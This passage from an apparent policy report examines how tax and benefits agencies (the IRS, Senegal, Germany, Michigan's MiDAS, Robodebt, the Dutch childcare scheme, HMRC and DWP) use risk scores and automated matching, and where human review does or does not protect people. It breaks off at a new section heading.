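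It is less clear whether the presumption covers DIF. IRS managers told TIGTA that DIF is not based on AI, but TIGTA calls it a supervised learning model, one that learns from cases with known outcomes. The manual's definition of AI includes machine learning and does not exclude a system for being simple. TIGTA's description fits that definition better, but if the managers' view prevails, the policy will not cover the IRS's best-known audit score.

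The formal process for overturning the presumption starts with the *accountable agency official*, usually an executive in the unit that uses the system. This official applies OMB's principal basis test. If the official concludes that the system does not meet the test, they must justify that conclusion in writing and record it in the agency's inventory of AI uses. The AI Assurance Team, a group of specialists from several units, then reviews the conclusion and advises the Data and Analytics Strategic Integration Board, which makes the final decision.

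Review by people outside the unit is a real safeguard, because the first official is responsible for the system's results and has an interest in keeping it running. The "principal basis" test has a weakness when several tools work in sequence. One model ranks the return, another picks the issues, and perhaps a third summarises the file. An official could plausibly argue that none is a principal basis for the audit, even if together they determine nearly everything about it.

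The manual requires high-impact systems to follow the same seven minimum practices as OMB's memorandum. The two most relevant here are "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability" and "consistent remedies or appeals". The manual does not specify who must look at a return, what they must look at, or when. It also contains no sole-basis rule, so the IRS could open an audit because of a score alone without breaking this policy, as long as it had followed the seven practices.

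The manual therefore doesn't require human review before every audit notice. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, reasonably proposes such a rule in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, which argues that "human input and review must be required before any enforcement action is taken".

The confusion may come from a ban in the part of the manual on generative AI. Employees may not use "any outputs from AI systems" in government business without direct human review to confirm that the information is true. The penalties go as far as dismissal. The ban appears in a list of prohibited uses addressed to users of generative AI, though its words, read alone, seem to cover every risk score. It also suits text much better than scores, because an employee can check a summary against the file, but no one can confirm that a return deserves a high risk score until someone has examined it.

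The retention periods in the same policy may also cause problems in disputes:

| Record | How long the IRS keeps it |
|---|---|
| Documentation of the AI use | The life of the system plus three years |
| Prompt logs | One year |
| Test logs | Until newer ones replace them |
| Incident logs | The life of the system |

The large-business audits that the IRS closed in fiscal 2023 took more than a year on average, according to TIGTA. If an employee used a language model to summarise a return before such an audit, the agency could delete the prompt before the audit ended and well before any appeal. The list has no entry for an individual return's score, though other retention schedules may cover it.

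### More systems and fewer people to supervise them

The inventory of the IRS's AI uses listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Better record-keeping accounts for part of the increase, since 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but entered the inventory only in 2023 or later. But the IRS started 84 of the 126 in the three years to June 2025. It classed 43 as tools for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of those were in operation.

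Most of these compliance and fraud tools produce a score or recommendation, which an official reviews before deciding whether to pursue an audit or investigation. GAO found two exceptions. One system decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had earlier flagged for possible identity theft. The other pauses a refund when a return shows signs of identity theft. An employee reviews the case only after the refund is paused, which is the same problem that automatic benefit suspensions have.

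The IRS has lost many of the people who understood these systems. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, between January and May 2025. The team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors. In March 2025 the agency suspended central reviews of AI systems, leaving supervision to the units that used them. The new manual restored only some of these reviews in February 2026. The rules are now stricter than in 2025, but it is doubtful that the IRS has enough staff to apply them well.

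GAO also describes a model that the IRS built to choose returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to choose returns they suspect are wrong. All three uses share one inventory entry, which IRS officials defended by saying the goals are similar. GAO's objection is more convincing, because a model can be suitable for research and still produce too many false positives for enforcement, and a single entry makes it easy to assess the system only once.

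Outsiders can check very little of this. Of the 126 uses, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. A search for "enforcement" in the IRS entries of the Treasury's January 2026 inventory returned no results, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*.

### Audits that find nothing

The IRS judges its selection methods partly by the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was. This is roughly the share of false positives, though it also includes audits where the examiner missed an error. TIGTA found that the rate was high, particularly for businesses. In one programme for corporate returns, nearly 50% of the audits closed between fiscal 2015 and 2018 left the tax bill unchanged.

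The anomaly model for mid-sized corporations replaced the older formula for some of those returns. The IRS can't tell whether the model works better than the formula, because the responsible division has no specific data on the results of audits the model selected. TIGTA found the same problem across the systems it examined. The IRS had tested them before deployment, mostly on past audits, but had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether they outperformed the old methods. The agency agreed to create one if staffing allows.

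A method of selecting audits can recover more money even when it has a higher no-change rate. The IRS has piloted a new model for selecting individual returns, and the audits it chose brought in more money per hour but left more returns unchanged. In a hypothetical example, one method leads to 100 audits that find 80 errors of $1,000 each, and another leads to 100 audits that find 50 errors of $4,000 each. The second recovers $200,000 instead of $80,000, but it puts 50 people through audits that find no errors, instead of 20. When TIGTA reported, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the new model. That decision is about how much trouble to cause honest taxpayers, and an examiner reviewing one return cannot make it.

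### How the target of the score affects Black taxpayers

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., January 2023) showed that the choice between finding many errors and finding large ones also affects who gets audited. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it statistically and compared audit rates using 2014 data. The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points higher than for others, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*. Black taxpayers were at least three times as likely to face an audit, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Black Americans Much More Likely to Face Tax Audits* (2023).

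Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system for low-income workers. About half of all IRS audits involved EITC claimants, and the IRS conducted 70% of audits by mail, according to ITEP (2023), a tax policy institute. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits. These shares imply that a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

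The study found no sign that individual agents were biased, and agents do not know the race of the people they audit. The disparity came largely from what the selection system predicted. *Disproportionate IRS Auditing of Black Taxpayers Shows Importance of Expanded Enforcement*, a summary by the campaign group 4taxfairness, contrasts predicting whether a return contains an error with predicting how much money is at stake. Elzayn and colleagues found that selecting for the largest amounts of unreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, whereas designing the system to minimise the no-change rate tended to increase them.

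The no-change rate has a serious weakness as a measure of success, because an agency can lower it by concentrating on small, common mistakes that are easy to confirm by post, such as a claim for a child who lived elsewhere for part of the year. Many of the people who make such mistakes are poor. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black and Elzayn, 2022), a study done with the IRS using anonymised returns and audits from 2010 to 2014, found the same choice "highly consequential" for how audits fall across income groups. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), also done with the IRS, found that better-optimised models selected more high-income taxpayers for audit.

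The racial disparity figures are from 2014 and may not describe current audits. But no examiner handling one EITC file at a time could have noticed the pattern. Researchers needed access to all the returns and a way of estimating race to find it.

### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

The best direct test of whether officials would choose audits better without these scores comes from Senegal. Officials there chose every audit at their own discretion until 2017, according to *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021).

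In the experiment, tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit programme, and a simple, transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' audits, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Staff were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. An earlier version of the paper put the evasion shortfall at 89%, and some accounts still use figures from that version. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a World Bank team has since reproduced the revised results.

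The researchers attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and poor data. An inspector may know that a shop declaring hardly any sales is always full, which would not appear in any tax record. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Inspectors also conducted the audits themselves and may have put less effort into cases they had not chosen. IGC, a research centre for developing economies, considers the main bottleneck to be the failure to carry out the audits. It also reports that firms rated the algorithm-selected audits less positively.

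Other results favour software. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), a study of property taxes also set in Senegal, found that algorithms valued buildings better than either officials or methods that combined the two. It attributes the gap to what officials didn't know, not to collusion with owners. Valuing a house is a narrower task than guessing who is hiding income, and most of the relevant facts are visible from the street.

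*Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, uses tax data on all sole proprietors in Italy to estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. Officials would still choose the other 90%, which seems the most sensible way to divide the work where data are reasonably good. An agency whose inspectors know much more than its databases contain should let them choose most of the cases, with some protection against favouritism.

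### Random checks and human choice in Germany

Germany has written this kind of mixture into law. Section 88(5) of its Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*) lets tax offices use automated risk management systems to decide which returns need further investigation. Since 2017, such a system has had to meet four conditions:

- It must select enough returns at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine the matters that the system flags.
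- Officials must be able to select cases for full examination themselves.
- The tax authorities must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

The first and third conditions deal with returns that the software wrongly passes. Suppose officials examine 1,000 random returns and find 50 with errors, of which the software had flagged 20. The office then knows that the software misses about 60% of the returns with errors, which it could not learn from flagged cases alone. An official who knows something about a local business can also remove its return from automatic processing.

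The second condition protects people from false positives by requiring an official to look at a flagged item before the office acts on it. This check normally takes place while the office is still working out the tax bill. The official may resolve the question from the file or write to ask for one receipt, so a false flag often burdens the taxpayer much less than an American audit would. To conduct a full external audit, a German office must issue a written audit order, and the taxpayer can file an objection to the order itself. American taxpayers have no comparable way to contest the start of an ordinary audit.

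The IRS does some of this by choice. It audits a random sample of returns for research, and its examiners can add issues that the model missed. But it can cut these practices when money is short, whereas a German tax office could do so only if parliament changed the law. The German law has gaps too. It does not specify how many random cases are enough or how closely an official must look, and it lets the authorities keep details secret if publishing them could endanger fair taxation. It also has no sole-basis rule, although an official who examines a flagged item will usually either find another ground for a correction or drop the matter.

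### Whether the audit is review enough

Some people would argue that close attention to selection is unnecessary because the audit is itself the human review. A flag doesn't change anyone's tax bill. It leads to an audit, in which a trained examiner looks at the evidence and the taxpayer can explain. On this view, checking flags beforehand duplicates the examiner's work and does it less well, because the classifier doesn't have the taxpayer's receipts.

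Much of this is right, because an honest deduction that the software scored as unusual will also look unusual to a classifier who has only the return. The check also has a financial cost. The IRS's estimate for the 14 reassigned classifiers works out to nearly $1.9 million in additional assessments per person per year. TIGTA also cites research suggesting that audits encourage other taxpayers to comply, so even an audit that leaves the return unchanged may have some public benefit.

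But the estimate omits the burden on the honest taxpayer, who spends days finding records, pays an accountant, and worries for months. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* lists avoiding such burdens among the goals of audit selection. When they are counted, a quick check beforehand can be worthwhile even if it prevents few audits. Suppose that a classifier needs 20 minutes per return, and that a field audit takes 20 hours of the examiner's time and 20 hours of the taxpayer's (invented figures again). Checking 100 returns takes about 33 hours and preventing one pointless audit saves 40, so the check is worthwhile if it stops a single such audit, provided that the classifier does not also reject returns that should be audited. For a mail audit that takes eight hours in all, the check would have to stop five.

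By this reasoning, a person should approve a field audit before the first letter goes out, while a short request for one document can usually go out without that approval. The examiner can give the approval if he or she has time to drop weak cases and no quota that discourages dropping them.

The argument fails completely when the taxpayer does not reply. The letter may have gone to an old address, or the person may not have understood it. If nobody answers a mail audit, the IRS normally disallows the credit or deduction, issues a notice of deficiency and, after 90 days without a petition, assesses the tax. The agency's Automated Correspondence Exam software can take such a case from the first letter to closure without an examiner. A flag can therefore lead to a debt without any person reviewing the evidence. Requiring an examiner to check the return against the IRS's own records before disallowing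 anything for lack of a reply would take far less work than reviewing every flag, and it would protect taxpayers whose cases no person would otherwise review.

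## Human decisions before benefits are refused, stopped or reclaimed

Many benefits agencies let software approve claims by itself but require an official to decide any refusal, suspension, debt or penalty. They do this because a wrongful suspension can leave a family unable to pay the rent, whereas a wrongful approval costs the public money, some of which the agency can recover.

Letting software approve claims but leaving refusals to humans protects claimants only if a reduced award counts as an adverse decision and any later debt gets its own human decision. Software that awards £300 a month to someone entitled to £400 has approved the claim but refused a quarter of it. If it awards too much, the excess can be reclaimed as a debt two years later.

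The official also has to decide before the money stops, using better evidence than the flag. Four well-known schemes failed on at least one of these points, although every agency had staff somewhere in the process. Only the Dutch agency used machine learning, while the others applied fixed rules or compared databases.

| Scheme | Technique | Data behind the flag | Human step on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
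| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–15 | Fixed rules | Employers' wage reports and claimants' statements | An investigator in some cases, nobody in the rest |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2016–19 | Data matching and an averaging formula | Annual tax records and fortnightly earnings reports | Staff checked debt notices |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands, from 2013 | Machine-learning risk score, alongside ordinary fraud investigations | Past applications and personal details, including nationality | An official examined high-scoring applications |
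| Child Benefit, UK, 2025 | Data matching | Airline passenger records and the list of claimants | Staff decided each suspension |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The agency wanted the software to decide as much of the claims process as possible, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). An earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of conditions, that the agency had written.

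The software compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days by post. If no answer arrived, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately lied. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software could not assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and intercepted the tax refunds of people who didn't pay.

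Many people did not respond because they had not seen the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another opinion that some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014, she did not respond, and a year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's notifications because she was no longer claiming benefits.

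An examiner had opened Cahoo's case, and the agency's witness testified that examiners were involved in the finding against her. Their involvement gave her little protection, because staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the software. A witness for the agency said that an examiner had made the decisions in the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the system's log marked them "batch", meaning automatic, and showed the case moving through its final stages within seconds.

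A consulting company had given the agency better advice, recommending that the software only propose decisions and that an examiner review them. But even this plan favored the software's proposals, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed. Staff were also reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh. The consultants wanted to change that culture, though the reluctance may have been the agency's most useful safeguard.

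The state later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases with and without an investigator:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

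The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). According to the state, in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

Investigators seem to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But a reversal rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Averaging wages over a whole quarter explains most of the reversals. Partway through the review of cases with some staff involvement, 72% of the reversals concerned findings that rested on such averages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

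A hypothetical worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging assigns $500 to every week, including the eight in which the worker earned nothing and truthfully said so. An investigator who followed agency policy would conclude that the worker had hidden eight weeks of wages. More time with the file would not have helped, because it contained only the quarterly total. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

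Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and had trained staff review all potential fraud cases. A settlement in a federal lawsuit made this and other reforms binding, including a delay in collection while an appeal is pending, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Before the reforms, some people had lost homes or gone bankrupt, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

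Michigan's legislature also changed the law. Section 54(m) of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936), as amended, bars the agency from basing a finding "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee must examine the facts and "independently determine" that the violation was intentional. This combines a sole-basis rule with a human decision requirement, and "independently" should rule out an employee who only works through the software's logic tree. The same section requires the agency to have weekly wage information from the employer before it finds fraud over unreported earnings. That requirement would have prevented more of the wrong findings than the human decision would, because it addresses the error that investigators kept confirming.

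### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake over a longer period. The welfare department took a person's income for the tax year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared the result with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

A student who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then had no job and claimed benefits from January to June, would have an averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The student's truthful reports of zero earnings would look false, and the formula would calculate a debt for every fortnight on benefits. Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay never changes, and people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have steady pay.

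Before the scheme, officials who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt instead made recipients explain earnings from several years earlier, and the department used the average if they couldn't. Better staff checks would not have solved this, because an employee who recalculated the debt from the same annual figure would have found the sum correct.

The scheme's method was itself unlawful, so an ordinary error rate cannot describe it. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The court later put the amount unlawfully claimed from around 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion. Some of these people may have owed money, but the department had not shown that they did. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

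The department's first remedy, also in November 2019, was to stop raising debts from averaged income alone. This sole-basis rule suited the problem well because it makes staff go back to payslips. Requiring a more senior official to sign each notice would have changed very little.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays a benefit that can cover a large part of parents' childcare costs. From 2013, it used a *risk classification model* to find applications that might be wrong. The model was trained on earlier applications and scored each new one. An official examined those with the highest scores.

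Here the human step came at the right point, before any refusal or repayment demand. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told why the model had given an application a high score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using it was discriminatory. An official reviewing the files one by one would have seen something to check in each parent's file, but could not have known how nationality had affected the selection.

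People, not the model, made the decisions that followed, and those decisions did the worst damage. The tax administration applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit for the year. For example, if a parent received €12,000 and could not document €400 of her own contribution, officials could demand the full €12,000 back (invented figures). The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. In separate fraud investigations, officials treated all the clients of a suspect childcare agency as suspects and stopped their benefits without evidence against each family.

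Tens of thousands of parents have since been recognised as victims. This number covers the whole campaign against fraud, so it is a poor measure of how often the model was wrong. The model probably led officials to examine more migrant parents, and the rule ruined parents over small mistakes. The tax administration has withdrawn the model, but better software would not have made the rule proportionate. A human decision requirement would not have done so either, because officials were already making the decisions.

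### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. In most cases, claimants must live in the UK. Those who move abroad often forget to report it or choose not to, and HMRC may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to compare the list of Child Benefit claimants with airline passenger records.

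Those records show who intended to travel, but not who boarded, and in this exercise they did not cover ferries or trains. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records could not establish where anyone lived. HMRC therefore began with a careful pilot in 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Experienced staff first checked HMRC's PAYE payroll records for current British employment and dropped 12% of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and immediately suspended their payments. It found 61% of them ineligible.

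When HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, the experienced staff were not yet available, so it used temporary staff and considered the payroll check too complicated for them. Participants at a workshop in May had agreed to move the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Nobody formally assessed how this would affect claimants. The data also covered absences over the previous five years, compared with 12 months in the pilot, and HMRC noticed this change only after the expansion had begun.

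HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions, because employees decided each suspension by hand. This formally placed a person between the match and the suspension, where most laws require one. But these employees were working from a travel record and no longer had the check that had caught many of its errors.

The mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. People in Northern Ireland flew out of Belfast, came home through Dublin and crossed the land border, so no record showed their return. Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to her two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child*. Some claims were for children born after the parent had supposedly left the country.

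Claimants then had a month to prove they lived in Britain. HMRC sent those who had travelled to a European Economic Area country a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It asked claimants for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from a school and a summary of their medical records.

HMRC opened 23,794 of these enquiries. By late July 2026 it had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive (Marks, 2026). Roughly three in five suspensions therefore affected someone entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland, the figure was 744 out of 826, or 90%. These figures may slightly overstate the errors, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone once the problems became public, and some ineligible claimants were probably accepted as a result.

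HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025 and ran a simplified payroll check on the suspended claims. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of the total, through that check alone. When it suspended the payments, HMRC already had evidence in another of its databases that these people worked in Britain.

The exercise restarted in March 2026 with only 50 new cases a week and a different order of steps. Staff now check payroll records before they open an enquiry, and claimants get a month to respond before any payment stops. HMRC also excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and uses ferry and rail records as well as flight records.

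Marks reports that HMRC found claimants ineligible in almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed under the new process. The final share may be higher, because in the 2025 exercise it rose from 8% of the cases closed by the end of November to about 40% as slower cases finished. A better-targeted check may still be wrong about many of the people it flags, but they now keep their money while they answer.

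### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Some agencies planned for human review from the start, with more encouraging but still mixed results. In Amsterdam's welfare office, caseworkers decide which new applications an investigator should look at more closely. The city tried to build a machine-learning system, called Smart Check, that could choose better and with less bias. A flag from the system would lead only to an investigation, and a person would still decide whether to refuse benefits.

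The city excluded nationality and gender from the model's inputs, but an early version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, according to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The developers adjusted the weights of the training cases to correct this, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. It was now biased against Dutch nationals and women, wrongly flagging them more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

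Requiring a human decision before refusal would not have made Amsterdam's model worth using. Applicants it wrongly flagged would still have faced questions about their bank accounts and living arrangements, for no benefit to anyone. Amsterdam learned this only because it compared the model with its caseworkers' existing practice, which few agencies do before they start using a model. The model was no improvement on the caseworkers, though the comparison doesn't show that they were fair.

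### Universal Credit advances

When DWP screens requests for Universal Credit advances, software can release the money, but only an employee can refuse it. This is the clearest working example of asymmetric automation in this field.

Before the model and its other data-driven checks, DWP made every Universal Credit claimant attend a face-to-face appointment to verify their circumstances before it paid an advance. For honest claimants the new system is a large improvement on average. The remaining burden falls unevenly, however. DWP compared how often the model flagged different groups in 2024–25, and how often reviewers then refused the request:

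| Group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a reviewer refuses a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 to 44 (comparison group for age) | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the most troubling. Suppose the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and reviewers refuse two of them (invented figures). The model would then flag 28 of every 1,000 requests from the older group, by the ratios in the table, and reviewers would refuse about three. About 25 honest older claimants would have to wait, compared with eight in the younger group. The reviewers prevent most of the harm, but they cannot undo the delay the flag has already caused.

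The pattern was different for non-UK nationals, whom the model flagged more than twice as often as UK nationals. Reviewers refused the flagged requests of both groups at practically the same rate. Requests made under foreign identities may contain more fraud. That would not show that foreigners cheat more because, as DWP points out, fraudsters lie about who they are. Reviewers may also share a bias with the model, which learned from the outcomes of past requests. The department's figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. After seeing confidential material, IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, was satisfied that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. But Amsterdam's experience suggests that leaving out a characteristic doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other details can stand in for it.

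The department's first analysis, from February 2024, found disparities for every characteristic it examined, including disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Campaigners want far more disclosure. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model assesses around a million people a year and that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret.

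The weakness of asymmetric automation is that nobody checks the approvals. DWP's control group helps because it includes requests that the model rated low risk. Like Germany's random tax checks, it can therefore reveal what the software misses. The low-risk claimants in the group wait a little longer although nothing about them looked suspicious, which seems reasonable if the sample is small.

### Avola, a rule engine with a caseworker

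Avola is a Dutch tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Its designers turned the legislation into rules, legal experts checked them, and the software applies them to an applicant's details. It contains no machine learning. Many Dutch public bodies list such tools in public algorithm registers, a practice that gained support after the childcare benefits scandal. One unnamed city's register entry for Avola stresses that the tool makes no decisions and that caseworkers have the final say.

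In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology examined the safeguards behind that assurance. They interviewed city staff and held workshops that also included ombudsman staff and civil society organisations. They then used a method from industrial safety to trace how each safeguard might fail.

In one scenario, the population register contains an old address for an applicant. Avola applies the law correctly to the outdated address and indicates that the applicant is ineligible. The caseworker trusts the result because the tool is supposed to just implement the law, and refuses the claim. A participant from a civil society group wondered whether caseworkers were short of time or had to justify to quality control staff every departure from the tool's recommendation, but the register did not contain this information.

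All of this is hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence that the tool had violated anyone's rights, and none of their eight participants was a caseworker or an applicant. Their most worrying discovery was in the city's own fundamental rights assessment. When asked how it measured Avola's errors, the city said they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without counting the errors, the city can't know that they are marginal or whether its caseworkers catch them. The register therefore presents caseworkers' discretion as a safeguard without evidence that it works.

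### Bank data under the 2025 fraud act

The UK's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 extends data matching to bank accounts. It lets DWP require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as savings above the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. Ministers assured Parliament that such a match would not be proof of wrongdoing, and that a DWP employee would look at the case before the department changed anyone's benefit.

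This assurance covers who decides, as HMRC's did in 2025, but what the employee will see besides the match matters more. Savings of £20,000 may include compensation that the benefit rules ignore, or money that the claimant holds for a relative, and a bank balance does not show either. The match is a reasonable starting point for an enquiry if the employee asks the claimant before suspending the payment. Otherwise, DWP will repeat the Child Benefit mistake with much poorer people.

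The Act is more specific about collecting debts. It lets the authorities take money directly from a debtor's bank account, but they must first examine bank statements to see what the person can afford and give the person a chance to respond. Compliance with these requirements is easier to check than compliance with a general promise that someone will review the case.

### The cost of waiting

Agencies have a serious case against making every payment wait for a human decision, or letting every doubtful payment continue. DWP overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. Overpayments also harm claimants who made honest mistakes, because they must repay money they have often already spent. Without targeted checks, agencies would have to question everyone. HMRC's alternative to using travel data was to ask all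 claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which would trouble millions of families to find a few thousand ineligible ones.

If an agency requires a person to decide but does not hire enough people, it replaces wrongful refusals with indefinite delays. In December 2022 Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. Criminals had targeted unemployment schemes during the pandemic, so many of these claims were probably fraudulent, but anyone with a genuine claim was still waiting for the agency to finish investigating.

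But the total amount of fraud is a poor argument for any particular shortcut. Civil Service World reports that DWP's advances model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, a tiny fraction of £9.5 billion. An agency should compare the cost of a particular safeguard with the savings from a particular check.

Child Benefit is worth £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. If HMRC had continued payments for one more month while it asked questions, the 9,300 ineligible claimants would have received about £1.1 million extra if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. That is roughly 2% to 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the exercise saved, and some of it could have been recovered. A month's notice would also have spared the 14,400 eligible families a sudden loss of income. The immediate suspensions were poor value even financially, once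 the cost of handling more than 22,500 telephone calls is included.

The balance is different for a first payment to someone the agency has never dealt with. A fraudster who receives an advance under a false name can disappear with it, so checking afterwards is nearly useless. It is reasonable to hold such a payment until an employee has reviewed it, as long as the employee does so promptly.

### When a suspension is a decision

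A suspended payment leaves a claimant without the money when rent is due, just as a stopped payment does. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view of Uber's temporary blocks on drivers' accounts. Agencies often describe a suspension as a pause that decides nothing, and in law this can be true. British legislation, for example, allows HMRC to suspend Child Benefit when a question arises about someone's entitlement, and the suspension does not settle that question.

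Duration is part of the difference. A one-day hold on an advance is close to an ordinary processing delay. HMRC finished 93% of its enquiries into eligible Child Benefit claimants by the end of December 2025. About 1,000 eligible families still had open enquiries then, some of them months after the first letter. Backdated payments eventually made up the amount, but families did not have the money when it was due.

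What happens if nobody acts matters even more. If payments restart after 14 days unless an official has found a specific reason to stop them, the agency has to act, and the suspension is a pause. If payments stay off until the claimant proves that she never left the country, the agency has in effect decided against her and offered her a chance to reverse the decision. HMRC's 2025 process worked in this second way, ending the benefit of anyone who did not respond. A human decision before such a suspension should meet the same standard as one before a refusal, including evidence beyond the match.

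HMRC has moved some way towards this. In November 2025 it promised to stop suspending claims at the outset based solely on travel data and a payroll check, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. Under the changes, claimants get at least a month to show they are entitled, and another month before HMRC considers ending the benefit. Someone who never receives the letters, perhaps because the family has moved to another street, could still lose the benefit over a flight they did not take. An official could telephone the child's school before HMRC ends a claim for lack of a reply.

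## How officials respond to AI advice

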